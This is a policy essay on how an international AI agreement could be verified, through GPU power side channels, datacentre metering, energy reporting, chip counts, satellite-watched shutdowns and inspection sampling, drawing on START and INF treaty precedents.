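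Rahman and Tajdari tried to recognise training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. They made 1,404 recordings on nine chip models. Their program was right 98.2 percent of the time and mistook 3.06 percent of other work for training. If inspectors checked each of the example's 57,000 chips once and none was training, that error rate would produce about 1,750 false accusations. Against the hardest disguises, accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent. The readings also come through the owner's software, so the owner could forge them unless the chips had special protection.

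Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided the forgery problem by clamping a probe around the power cables of a single H200, a newer Nvidia chip. From five-second recordings, they could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. They also tested four ways to disguise training. The most effective mixed small model updates with ordinary inference, and they at first detected it only 48 to 88 percent of the time. Detection rose to at least 98 percent when they added a rule that looked for the brief dip in power during each update. They designed the rule for this disguise, so it might do less well against a new one. However, the disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

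Scher and Thiergart preferred an approach in which inspectors record permitted work and flag anything that looks different. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200. The monitor caught all 188 training episodes hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but at that rate, probes on all 57,000 chips would raise about 155,000 false alarms a day.

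The owner could also sabotage the method by secretly training while inspectors made their recordings. In one test, Kimpson added 18 five-second pieces of training to the 340 pieces used to set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed one kind of disguised training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

All three experiments need access to individual chips, or at least to their readings. A site's declared power draw would cover everything behind one meter. Kimpson, Baker and Graham looked for the one-second cycle in that combined signal in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), using simulated data based on Ko and Zhu's model. When the owner did not try to hide the training, they detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

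The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent. Hourly figures or monthly bills would not show the cycle at all.

A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a false alarm rate of 1 percent per period would mean about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from many periods, which cut false alarms to about one day in a thousand. They also tried eight ways to disguise training. The most successful was varying the amount of work in each cycle, and its strongest form escaped detection in 73 percent of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the combined test still caught 87 percent of these runs. In a small experiment, the disguise also nearly doubled the compute needed to reach the same result.

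A cheat might do better with a battery between the meter and the chips, which could smooth out the cycle without slowing the training. Inspectors could respond by moving the meter between the battery and the chips. The test can also mistake other work with a regular cycle for training. Some data centers may install batteries simply to protect the grid.

No published study appears to have tested any of these methods on disguised training at a working data center. The experiments on real hardware used one to eight chips at a time, and the facility study used no site data of its own. Kimpson and colleagues plan to try their method on a real group of chips but do not yet have the equipment.

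### Energy reporting that already exists

Some governments already collect energy figures from data centers for environmental and planning reasons. The European Union has the most developed system. Under a regulation the European Commission adopted in March 2024, owners send figures to a European database, including how efficiently each site uses energy. The Government of Ireland's *Data Centre Energy and Sustainability Performance Reporting Obligations* explains that the rule applies to data centers whose computers can draw at least 500 kilowatts. Member states may lower this threshold but not raise it.

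The 500-kilowatt threshold is low enough for most limits on compute. That much power could run about 360 of the chips in the example, which would need 22 years to do 10^26 calculations. An owner would have to link many unreported sites to carry out a large training run.

In other ways, the system would be of little use to a treaty partner. Owners report once a year, so a 51-day training run could end long before anyone saw the figures. According to *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the European Data Centre Association (EUDCA), the EU publishes only national and EU-wide totals. EUDCA adds that data centers used solely for defence or civil protection are exempt, although a rival government might worry about those most.

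The European Commission published an analysis of the first reports in July 2025. It has since drafted a rating scheme for data centers and registered it on 26 March 2026, according to the law firm Philip Lee. Under the draft (European Commission, 2026), the database would issue an electronic label based on each site's figures. The label could make sites easier to compare, but Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) objects that it ignores the efficiency of the computers themselves. Converting megawatts into calculations would require knowing that efficiency.

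The United States is at an earlier stage. In March 2026 the Energy Information Administration, the federal agency for energy statistics, announced three trial surveys in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. It planned to ask 196 companies about at least one data center each, on topics including electricity use, energy sources and details of the servers (EIA, 2026). The Department of Energy (2026) told Senator Elizabeth Warren that companies did not have to answer, because the agency had permission only for a voluntary survey.

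In April the agency announced plans for a mandatory survey, according to *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026), a press release from Warren's office. The agency intended to finish the trials by the end of September and then develop the mandatory version. The American survey could be more useful than the European label for estimating compute if the agency keeps the questions about servers and shares the answers for individual sites. Neither system covers data centers in China, and an agreement would probably have to include China to have much effect.

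## Why open declared sites do not rule out hidden ones

A display or a power meter can confirm what is at a declared site, but an undeclared site has neither. Suppose a country declares 40 data centers and opens all of them to satellites, meters and inspectors. If every figure is right, the other side knows that those 40 match the declaration, but it still doesn't know whether the country has another one.

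*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes whether a declaration is correct from whether it is complete. It estimates that the overall chance of detecting a violation is roughly the chance at the weakest point, because a government that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught. If inspectors had a 95 percent chance of catching a violation at a declared site and a 20 percent chance of finding a hidden site, a careful cheat would have a 20 percent chance of being caught, even if inspectors raised the 95 percent to 99.

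The problem also came up in the debate over the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Delayed Inspections* argued that if Iran broke its obligations again, it would do so at a hidden site rather than a monitored one. On this view, the agreement should be judged by how well inspectors could find and enter sites that Iran had not declared.

### What limited the problem for missiles

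START made it hard to build, base or test a missile anywhere except at a known place. Article V of the treaty, as published by the U.S. State Department, confines deployed silo launchers to silo bases, so a satellite photograph of one anywhere else would reveal a violation without anyone having to count launchers. The rule helped less with mobile launchers, which could legally leave their restricted areas for some purposes.

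Production was easier to control, because mobile missiles came from very few plants. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* names Votkinsk and Pavlograd in the Soviet Union and Promontory in Utah as the plants where each side could station monitors. Every vehicle or container large enough to hold a monitored item had to leave through one designated gate, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, an official American commentary. Article V also barred owners from removing first-stage rocket motors with attached nozzles from these plants, unless the motors were already part of an assembled stage or missile. This presumably made it harder to finish a missile elsewhere.

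Flight tests gave some further protection. A country would hardly rely on a new type of missile without testing it, and the other side could detect the tests. But an extra copy of a missile that had already passed its tests would not need testing.

Counting missiles at the plant gate gave monitors a total, which displays could not provide. If monitors counted 50 missiles leaving a plant and the owner could account for only 45 as deployed, stored, fired or destroyed, five were missing, even if no satellite had ever seen those five.

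### START's short list of suspect sites

The gate count did not cover missiles that a country assembled at another plant. START therefore allowed suspect-site inspections to confirm that nobody was secretly assembling mobile missiles or their first stages.

Under START, inspectors could make suspect-site inspections only at facilities on an agreed list, not wherever the evidence pointed. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, the list had three sites for each side. These inspections counted toward a quota of 15 a year that also covered visits to check updated data, and no facility could receive more than two a year. Each side could therefore make at most six suspect-site inspections a year, and had to rely on satellites and spies to find a secret plant anywhere else.

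New START dropped both the suspect-site list and the monitors at the gates. Linton Brooks, who negotiated START, said the monitoring at Votkinsk dated from a time when American officials worried about large numbers of spare missiles and launchers. That "has proven not to be a genuine worry," he said, as quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. He may well be right, but the monitors could be one reason the spare missiles never appeared.

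### Why an undeclared data center is harder to find

No comparable rules confine data centers to known places. Tens of thousands of them already exist, and most have nothing to do with advanced AI.

| | Mobile missiles under START | AI data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted locations | Listed bases and plants, with exceptions for movement | Anywhere with enough power and cooling |
| Production | A few assembly plants, with monitors at the gates | Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, but no treaty monitors count them |
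| Testing | Flight tests that the other side can detect | No outdoor test needed |
| Identification | A unique number on each missile, listed under the treaty | Many chips have identifiers, but there is no international register |
| Innocent lookalikes | Few | Ordinary data centers and some other industrial buildings |

Scher and Thiergart think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other kinds. They add that analysts may struggle to tell data centers from other industrial buildings, although cooling equipment could help. Epoch AI's later work partly answers the second point, but Epoch often has permits or company announcements to work from. The first point still seems right, because other data centers, such as a bank's, need cooling too.

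Their case for infrared is that a data center may stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day because its chips and cooling run constantly. They cite no test of this possibility, and other plants that operate day and night might look much the same. They rate both kinds of satellite monitoring as highly feasible within a year, but this rating covers only whether governments could set up the monitoring, not whether it would find most hidden sites.

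The chance of finding a hidden data center depends heavily on its size. Scher and Thiergart think a search for buildings may work if an agreement covers only sites with more than 50,000 chips. By their figures for Nvidia's H100 chip, a site with 50,000 chips would need about 65 megawatts. A site with 5,000 would need only about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and they doubt that analysts could reliably find it.

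If each chip can do 10^15 calculations a second and runs at 40 percent utilization, a site with 5,000 chips would take about 19 months to do 10^26 calculations, which may be too slow to cause concern. But developers can train one AI system across several data centers, and 20 such sites working together would need about a month, plus some time lost to the distance between them. An agreement might therefore have to cover sites that are too small to stand out.

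Small sites can also do more computing each year. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the number of calculations chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, work that takes 6 megawatts today would take about 1.5 megawatts in three years.

### Combining weak evidence

Baker and colleagues divide undeclared computing into two cases. In the first, a known AI data center contains chips that its owner has not reported. Inspectors could guard against this by checking the building's design, including during construction, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear facilities. In the second case, the whole site is missing from the declaration, and the verifying side has to find it.

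For this they would combine several sources:

- Satellite or aerial images, including infrared, could point to buildings that might be data centers.
- Suppliers' records could show who has been buying specialised equipment, since a data center needs much more than chips.
- News reports and social media posts could reveal construction that nobody has declared.
- Inspectors could then visit the places that looked most suspicious.

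An image of a large building with rows of chillers is weak evidence of a hidden data center. The case for a visit is much stronger if a supplier's records also show deliveries of data center equipment to that address and the owner has declared nothing there. A fixed list of suspect sites, like the one in START, would be of little use because nobody could name the most likely sites in advance.

Baker and colleagues still class all four methods as supplementary, because they are too limited or too easy for a determined state to defeat. They argue for using them anyway because a cheating state's efforts to avoid one method may expose it to another. For example, hiding a site from satellites probably costs more and involves more people, any of whom might reveal it.

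They put more weight on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors and Google's Gemini paper lists 1,254, and these counts may not include the people who built and maintained the data centers. But a secret project could involve far fewer people, especially if AI systems take over more of the engineering.

### Counting chips from the factory

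Both groups of researchers would rather keep track of the chips than search for the buildings. Since so few plants make the most advanced chips, an agreement could count them at the source, much as START's monitors counted missiles at the gate. The total would then give analysts a figure to compare with the declarations:

unaccounted chips = chips made − chips at declared sites − chips confirmed destroyed

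Chips in transit or in warehouses would have to count as being at declared sites. If nearly all chips are then accounted for, too few are left to fill a large hidden site, and nobody has to prove that every unexplained building is harmless. If 100,000 chips are missing, the other side knows that something is wrong, even if it doesn't yet know where to look.

Baker and colleagues propose verifying the location and owner of a random sample of chips, from manufacture until destruction. The sample can be surprisingly small. Suppose a register lists 5 million chips and 50,000 of them, or 1 percent, are not where they should be. The chance that 300 random checks find at least one missing chip is:

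1 − 0.99^300 = 0.95

If only 5,000 chips are missing, reaching the same odds takes about 3,000 checks. This is a confirming check, because a chip that left a declared site last year is still missing today.

The calculation assumes that inspectors can reliably identify each chip, and Scher and Thiergart warn that ordinary serial numbers would not stand up to a determined cheat. It also assumes that inspectors can get to the chips, which satellites cannot see. Counting chips may therefore make up for a weak search for hidden sites, but it requires sending inspectors into the declared ones.

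Scher and Thiergart describe a way to reduce these visits, in which each chip proves roughly where it is by how quickly it answers signals from servers in known places. They estimate that this would take two to four years to develop and install. The chips would also need to hold secret keys that their owner could not extract, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips are secure enough.

### The chips already sold

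Chips that companies have already sold are the harder part of the total to count. The INF Treaty had a similar gap for missiles that left Votkinsk before the inspectors arrived. Scher and Thiergart write that millions of AI chips exist and that, as far as they know, nobody has tracked them centrally.

Outside estimates are too rough to fill the gap. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data center chips in 2023, and a forecast that it would ship between 1.5 and 2 million H100s in 2024. The forecast's range spans half a million chips, enough for 100 sites with 5,000 each. Both figures are old, and sales have since grown rapidly. Even Epoch AI's database covers less than half of the world's AI compute, by its own central estimate. No agreement requires anyone to declare the rest, so it is not hidden in any legal sense, but outsiders are clearly far from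 a firm total.

Manufacturers could do much better from their own sales records, at least for the first buyer. Resold chips would be more difficult to follow.

The gap should matter less over time as new, tracked chips make up more of the world's compute. But better algorithms let the same chips do more, so a stock of old, missing chips could remain useful for some time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a system that needed 10,000 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later.

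### How declarations narrow the search

Even an incomplete declaration can help analysts find the sites it leaves out. They can list places that use a lot of electricity or look like data centers, cross off each one that a verified declaration explains, and examine the rest.

Suppose a country has 400 such places, one of which is a hidden AI data center, and the other side may inspect 15 a year. If the inspectors pick at random, their chance of finding it in a year is 15 in 400, or about 4 percent. If declarations account for 340 of the places, the inspectors can pick from the other 60, and the chance rises to 15 in 60, or 25 percent. The same satellite budget would also buy nearly seven times as many images of each remaining place.

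This works well only if the duty to declare covers more than AI data centers. Satellites can't easily tell one kind of data center from another, so a list of AI sites alone would leave all the ordinary data centers unexplained. Scher and Thiergart suggest that owners might have to register any data center using more than about 1 megawatt, enough for roughly 1,000 H100s, even if it has no AI chips. They think this could cover thousands or tens of thousands of sites. Some of these sites run classified government networks, and few governments would want to list them or open them to inspectors.

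A 10-megawatt threshold would be much easier to manage. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centers above that size worldwide, though there are surely more now. But that threshold would leave out a site with 5,000 H100s.

Someone would also have to check a sample of the sites declared to have no AI chips, since a false declaration would wrongly rule out a site that has them. A comprehensive duty to declare would still make searches much more useful. Today, finding an unexplained data center proves nothing, because its owner had no obligation to report it. Under such a duty, an undeclared large data center would itself be a violation, like a silo outside a declared base, and the other side would not have to show what its chips were doing.

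## What an AI display duty would say, and which inspections it could spare

A treaty duty to help satellites monitor data centers could have four parts. Owners would declare each site's location and size, report its power use, leave its cooling and power equipment uncovered, and show something on request. Researchers have published versions of the first two. I extrapolated the last two from the missile treaties, and no published proposal for AI appears to include them.

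| Part of the duty | What the owner would do | Nearest treaty precedent | Origin of the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | List the coordinates, power capacity, chip types and outdoor equipment of every data center above 1 megawatt | START's data exchange and site diagrams | Published, except for the equipment list |
| Metered power | Share regular readings from a meter that both sides trust | Recordings of missile test flights under START | Meters are published; the exchange of readings is an extrapolation |
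| No concealment | Keep cooling and power equipment in view of satellites | Article IX of START | Extrapolation |
| Display | Shut down part of a site for a few hours on request | Displays under the INF Treaty and START | Extrapolation |

The 1-megawatt threshold comes from Scher and Thiergart's idea for a register of data centers. Owners would have to declare chip types because nobody can work out how much computing a site can do from its megawatts without knowing which chips it uses. They would also have to report new gas turbines and mobile coolers before using them, since both can let a site exceed its declared capacity.

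For the second part, Baker and colleagues propose power meters as one piece of a larger system. Computers that the inspecting side trusts would repeat some of the owner's declared work, and the meters would help show whether the declared work added up to the site's total. Without the repeated work, power readings would be a much weaker check.

The rule against concealment could copy START's wording and ban any measure that impedes remote verification of the equipment, whatever the owner's motive. It should also limit the size of weather covers and how long they can stay in place, which START did not do. Existing buildings are a harder problem, because Amazon's standard design keeps the cooling indoors for commercial reasons and few governments would order a company to rebuild. A treaty could exempt such buildings but allow more inspections of them, which would give owners a reason to put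 the cooling outside in new buildings.

### A shutdown on request

A display could begin with one government naming a declared site and one hall within it. The owner would have six hours to cut that hall's power draw to almost nothing, and would then have to keep it there for another six hours while satellites took thermal images and the meter recorded the drop. MIRI's 2026 summary of ways to verify an AI agreement includes chip counts, activity logs and power readings, but no shutdown of this kind.

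A shutdown would test whether the meter covers the whole hall. If the reading fell to zero and the chillers stayed warm, the computers would probably be running on electricity from somewhere else. The shutdown would also test the owner's site plan, because the chillers that went cold should be the ones the plan assigns to that hall.

However, an owner with a hidden generator could use the six hours' notice to switch it off too. To catch this, analysts would need a thermal image from before the request and a way to convert heat into megawatts. The owner could help by running the hall at a quarter, half and full power during the display, so that analysts could see how warm the chillers get at each level. If a later surprise image showed more heat than the metered power could account for, inspectors would have reason to visit. A careful cheat could still distort the scale by running the hidden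 generator at every level except zero. None of this appears to have been tested in published work.

The disruption would be modest. Training programs usually save their progress at intervals, so a run could resume after losing some hours. Two six-hour displays a year would take about 0.14 percent of a hall's operating time. A hall that serves users would have to pass its requests to other sites, and the owner would have to reduce a large electrical load gradually to avoid disturbing the grid.

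A shutdown does not show what the chips were doing beforehand, so it is weaker than a START display, which showed the launchers that the treaty limited.

### Four possible limits

How many inspections the duty could replace depends on what the treaty limits.

| Limit | What satellites and power data can settle | What still needs an inspector or a device | Could routine visits fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
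| Size of each site | Whether a site is far above the limit | Checking meters and indoor cooling | Yes, by a lot |
| Total number of chips | Roughly how many chips a site could run at full power | Counting and identifying the chips | Only a little |
| Compute per training run | Which sites used too little energy for a forbidden run | Checking what the chips calculated | Not until trusted devices are in place |
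| Halt on training | Whether a closed site has stayed closed | Checking the work at sites that remain open | Yes at closed sites, no at open ones |

### A cap on the size of each site

If a treaty capped each site at 100 megawatts of capacity, estimates based on cooling equipment would reveal a large excess, but the owner could dispute a small one.

A counting rule could avoid much of the argument, as one did for warheads under START. The two governments would agree on a number of megawatts for each model of cooling unit and multiply it by the number of units at a site. If one model of tower counted as 30 megawatts, a site with four would count as 120 and break the limit, even if the owner ran the fans at half speed. Some sites would be counted as having more capacity than they had, much as the United States had to count empty Peacekeeper silos. But analysts could check compliance from photographs,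 and inspectors would mainly need to visit sites with indoor cooling.

This limit would do little to restrain training. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately make the pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large systems across many separate data centers with little loss of efficiency. Ten 100-megawatt sites could then do nearly the same work as one 1,000-megawatt site, and all ten would be legal. MIRI likewise warns that monitoring only large data centers encourages cheats to spread training across small ones.

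A cap on site size therefore resembles the 1972 limit on launchers, which satellites could check but which let both sides add warheads.

### A cap on total chips

A cap on the total number of chips addresses the problem of many small sites, but satellites cannot see chips. Power capacity is only a rough guide to their number, because the owner of a site that can run 57,000 chips at full power could install more and run them at lower power, or keep some in storage.

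The treaty would probably also have to count each faster chip as more than one chip. Otherwise an owner could double a site's compute by replacing its chips with ones twice as fast.

Inspectors could do this work fairly soon. According to MIRI, they could visit data centers to count chips, look for signs of tampering and set up cameras, all with current technology. The cameras might allow longer gaps between visits.

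Power data could help inspectors decide which sites to visit first. If a site's power draw rose by 20 megawatts and its owner had reported no new chips, that site should move up the list. But a steady power draw could not confirm that a site had the chips its owner had reported, so a treaty could not safely cancel many routine visits.

### A cap on each training run

An energy record could show that some sites had not broken a limit on training compute. In the earlier example, a run of 10^26 calculations used about 122,000 megawatt-hours. A site that used only 30,000 in a year could not have done it alone, even with chips twice as efficient. But five such sites could have done it together, so analysts would have to add up the energy use of all sites that might be cooperating, which would leave most large companies under suspicion.

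For those companies, someone has to check the computations themselves. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data center computations cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. They think satellites and intelligence can reveal the "broad shape" of another country's computing and power infrastructure, but outsiders cannot reliably learn in detail what its computers are doing.

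Under one proposed scheme, owners would install specialised verification hardware in their data centers, and the governments would build a separate data center that both sides had checked. Computers there could analyse sensitive records and report whether the owner had followed the rules, without revealing the records to either government.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify AI rules. Three use technology on or near the chips and still have unsolved technical problems. The other three rely on people, such as whistleblowers, and could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work.

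Visits would probably increase at first, because inspectors would have to check the new hardware for tampering. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) roughly estimated that the direct costs of inspecting verification mechanisms built into chips would be no higher than those governments already accept for inspecting civilian nuclear programs, provided that the rules covered only compute-intensive AI development in data centers. The comparison needs updating, because companies have installed many more chips since then.

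### A halt on training

Some bans are easy to verify from a distance. Nuclear tests, for example, send sound waves and airborne particles across borders, and an international network of 300 sensor stations helps detect them. A training run sends out nothing comparable, so the evidence has to come from the data center.

If a treaty stopped training but let companies continue to serve users, inspectors would have to tell the two apart. MIRI suggests classifying the work by its power draw, logging the chips' activity, or repeating some of the work on trusted machines. Chips that could serve users but not train new systems would help, though manufacturers would have to design them specifically to prevent training.

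A halt that closed whole sites would be much easier to check from above. A closed site should draw almost no power and stay cold, whereas a large training run would keep it warm for weeks. Even one clear thermal image a week would give analysts about seven chances to notice a 51-day run, though images that infrequent could easily miss a crew rearming a missile, which might take only 12 hours.

Owners should have to disconnect the chips from power rather than leave them idle. The experiments on A100 chips suggested that an accurate power meter could miss hidden work equal to about 5 percent of an idle chip's full capacity. If the same were true at a site with 57,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 calculations a second, the hidden work could reach 10^26 calculations in about 13 months. Disconnected chips would have no idle power draw to hide that work.

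Inspectors might visit a closed site once to confirm the disconnection and seal the switches. After that, satellites and meters could do most of the monitoring. The difficulty is that companies would have to give up the income from every site they closed.

### Fifteen visits instead of sixty

Suppose a treaty covers 60 declared sites, and the inspecting side has been visiting all of them every year. It now proposes to visit only 15, chosen at random. If one site is violating the treaty, the chance that inspectors visit it in a given year is:

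15 ÷ 60 = 0.25

If four sites are violating the treaty, the chance that inspectors visit at least one is:

1 − (45/60 × 44/59 × 43/58 × 42/57) = 0.69

With 60 visits, inspectors would reach every violating site and find the violation if they recognised it. Displays and power data could replace 45 of those visits only if they gave inspectors good reasons to visit some sites before others.

Satellite estimates of cooling show how well this could work for a limit on site size. Epoch AI's estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 percent of the time. If the remaining errors are split evenly between overestimates and underestimates, about 10 percent of honest sites will look more than 1.4 times as large as they are.

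Suppose inspectors visit every site that looks more than 1.4 times its declared size. They will spend about six visits on honest sites, which leaves nine for the 54 sites that attracted no suspicion. If *d* is the chance that a violating site looks too large, the chance that inspectors visit it is:

*d* + (1 − *d*) × 9/54

When *d* is 10 percent, the same as for an honest site, the answer is still 25 percent, so the images add no information. For the answer to reach 90 percent, *d* has to be 88 percent. The table shows how *d* depends on the size of the violation, assuming the errors, measured as ratios, follow a bell curve.

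| True size compared with declared size | Chance that the site looks too large | Chance of a visit that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 28% | 40% |
| 1.5 times | 60% | 67% |
| 2 times | 91% | 93% |
| 3 times | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Fifteen well-chosen visits would therefore be nearly as good as 60 at catching an owner who had doubled a site's permitted size, but much worse at catching one who had added 20 percent. If the treaty limited chips and the owner had secretly installed better ones, the images would not reveal the change, and the chance of visiting that site would stay at 25 percent. If a halt closed 40 of the 60 sites, inspectors could concentrate on the 20 still open and would have a 75 percent chance of visiting any given one.

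The odds of visiting a violator improve with time. After the first year, inspectors will know why some honest sites looked too large and can visit other sites instead. Even if sites are chosen at random, an owner who keeps up a violation for four years has a 68 percent chance of being visited at least once. A fixed rotation would reach all 60 sites in four years, but after each visit the owner would know that the next three years would be free of inspections.

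The duty would save no visits in the first year, because inspectors would have to go to every site to check the meter, trace the power cables and identify the cooling equipment. START also began with a round of inspections to confirm the original declarations.

It might be more useful to redirect the 45 visits saved each year after that than to cancel them. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, the early system for inspecting civilian nuclear programs concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Governments strengthened it after Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections. An AI treaty could replace some of the saved visits with a right to inspect suspicious undeclared sites.

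### What disclosure would cost

A list of coordinates could help someone sabotage or bomb a data center. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* argues that governments have already managed similar or worse worries. Nearly every country agreed to disclose where its nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they based their nuclear weapons.

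This is a good precedent for sharing locations, but it is less reassuring about the risk of military attack. Submarines and mobile missiles could leave their declared bases and hide, and silos protected fixed missiles. A data center has no silo to protect it, and its owner could not move it into hiding or shuffle it among empty shelters, as the MX plan proposed for missiles.

For the largest sites, however, a rival government would learn little from coordinates that its satellites had not already found. The list of substations and cooling units might be more useful to an attacker, because it would show which equipment the site most depends on. A treaty could reduce this risk by requiring states to declare total capacity and equipment types but not how the equipment is connected. Inspectors could check the connections during their first visit and leave the drawings at the site.

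Secret government work makes disclosure harder. Harack and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive purposes, and that a future treaty might have to cover even those uses. They describe a "transparency-security tradeoff," in which the openness a state needs to prove its compliance may also make it less secure. Among other practices, they recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. If a country put its AI computers inside a missile base, a rival checking the computers would also be looking closely at the base.

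Companies would worry more about trade secrets. An hourly power record might reveal when a developer started and finished a large training run, so a competitor could guess when to expect a new AI system. Readings taken twice a second could reveal more about how the training worked. A display duty would bring fewer foreign inspectors into the building, but it would give the other side a continuous record that occasional visits would not provide. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without enough restraint could expose secrets, hold back innovation and concentrate information and power.

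China would give up more secrecy than the United States by making the same declaration, because so much about American data centers is already public.

China would have another reason to object to declaring its chips. The United States restricts which chips Chinese companies can buy, and in November 2026 Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced one available to them under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules, including for data centers abroad where Chinese customers rent computing power. American officials could use a list of chips at each Chinese site to look for any that buyers had obtained by getting around these rules. China might therefore refuse to declare chip types unless the United States relaxed its controls or promised not to use the list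 to enforce them.

START made its displays more even-handed by including bombers, but it is not obvious what the equivalent would be for data centers.

### Coordinates for the other government only

According to FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Related Agreements*, an official American commentary, the Soviet Union wanted to keep the locations of its sensitive facilities from the public, although such information about American facilities was normally unclassified. The two governments put the coordinates in a separate confidential agreement, signed on the same day as START. They also withheld the site diagrams from the public, because these included coordinates. The US Senate received the full text with a classified analysis.

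Article VIII of START, in the text published by the U.S. State Department, barred both sides from releasing the coordinates and diagrams unless they agreed otherwise. Each side could publish the attached photographs and most of the original weapons data, which was current as of 1 September 1990. Officials could see the confidential information if they needed it to carry out the treaty. A similar rule in New START also protected the missiles' identifying numbers.

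This did not protect the sites from the government most likely to attack them, because that government received the coordinates. It may have made sabotage harder for terrorists and for countries without good satellites. The same rule could give smaller or less well-known data centers some protection, but it would not help sites whose addresses are already public.

An AI display duty would not solve the problem of trade secrets. Missile bases had no commercial rivals, but American and Chinese AI developers compete with each other. A government that received confidential power readings might pass them to its own companies, and the other side would find this hard to detect.

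One answer is to send the readings to the mutually checked data center that Harack and colleagues propose. Its computers could report that a site had stayed within its limit without revealing the hourly figures. Applying their idea to power readings is another extrapolation, and it would work only if both governments trusted the computers.

Confidentiality would also prevent independent researchers, who have found much of the public evidence about large data centers, from comparing their photographs of a site with its owner's declaration. START's secrecy is one reason it is still hard to tell how well its displays worked. An AI treaty could keep the coordinates private but publish national totals, along with the number of displays each side had requested and refused.

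### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China have started to talk about AI, but their public statements do not mention verification. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, would meet by November. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

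War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that these arrangements include no way to verify or enforce anything. It describes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency," but he was explaining a proposal to report incidents, not to declare data centers.

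Even incident reports would take some preparation. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said the US and Chinese governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to report to each other. He thought whether the channel lasted would depend on how it protected sensitive information.

By 11 November the plan for the dialogue was to share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

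Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement released after the talks. Even if the promise were in writing, a satellite could not check it. Trump also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which makes a treaty with foreign inspectors seem unlikely for now.

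The incident channel could still become useful for verification. START's notices, including those about displays, went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, and each side had to acknowledge a notice within an hour. If the United States and China built a reliable channel for AI incidents, they could later use it to exchange declarations and request displays.

In 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* recommended starting with a limited system for AI, because the strongest nuclear verification systems all developed from weaker ones. The dialogue has not reached even that stage. As an easy first step, each government could give the other the coordinates and capacity of its ten largest civilian data centers, most of which the other side's satellites have probably photographed already.
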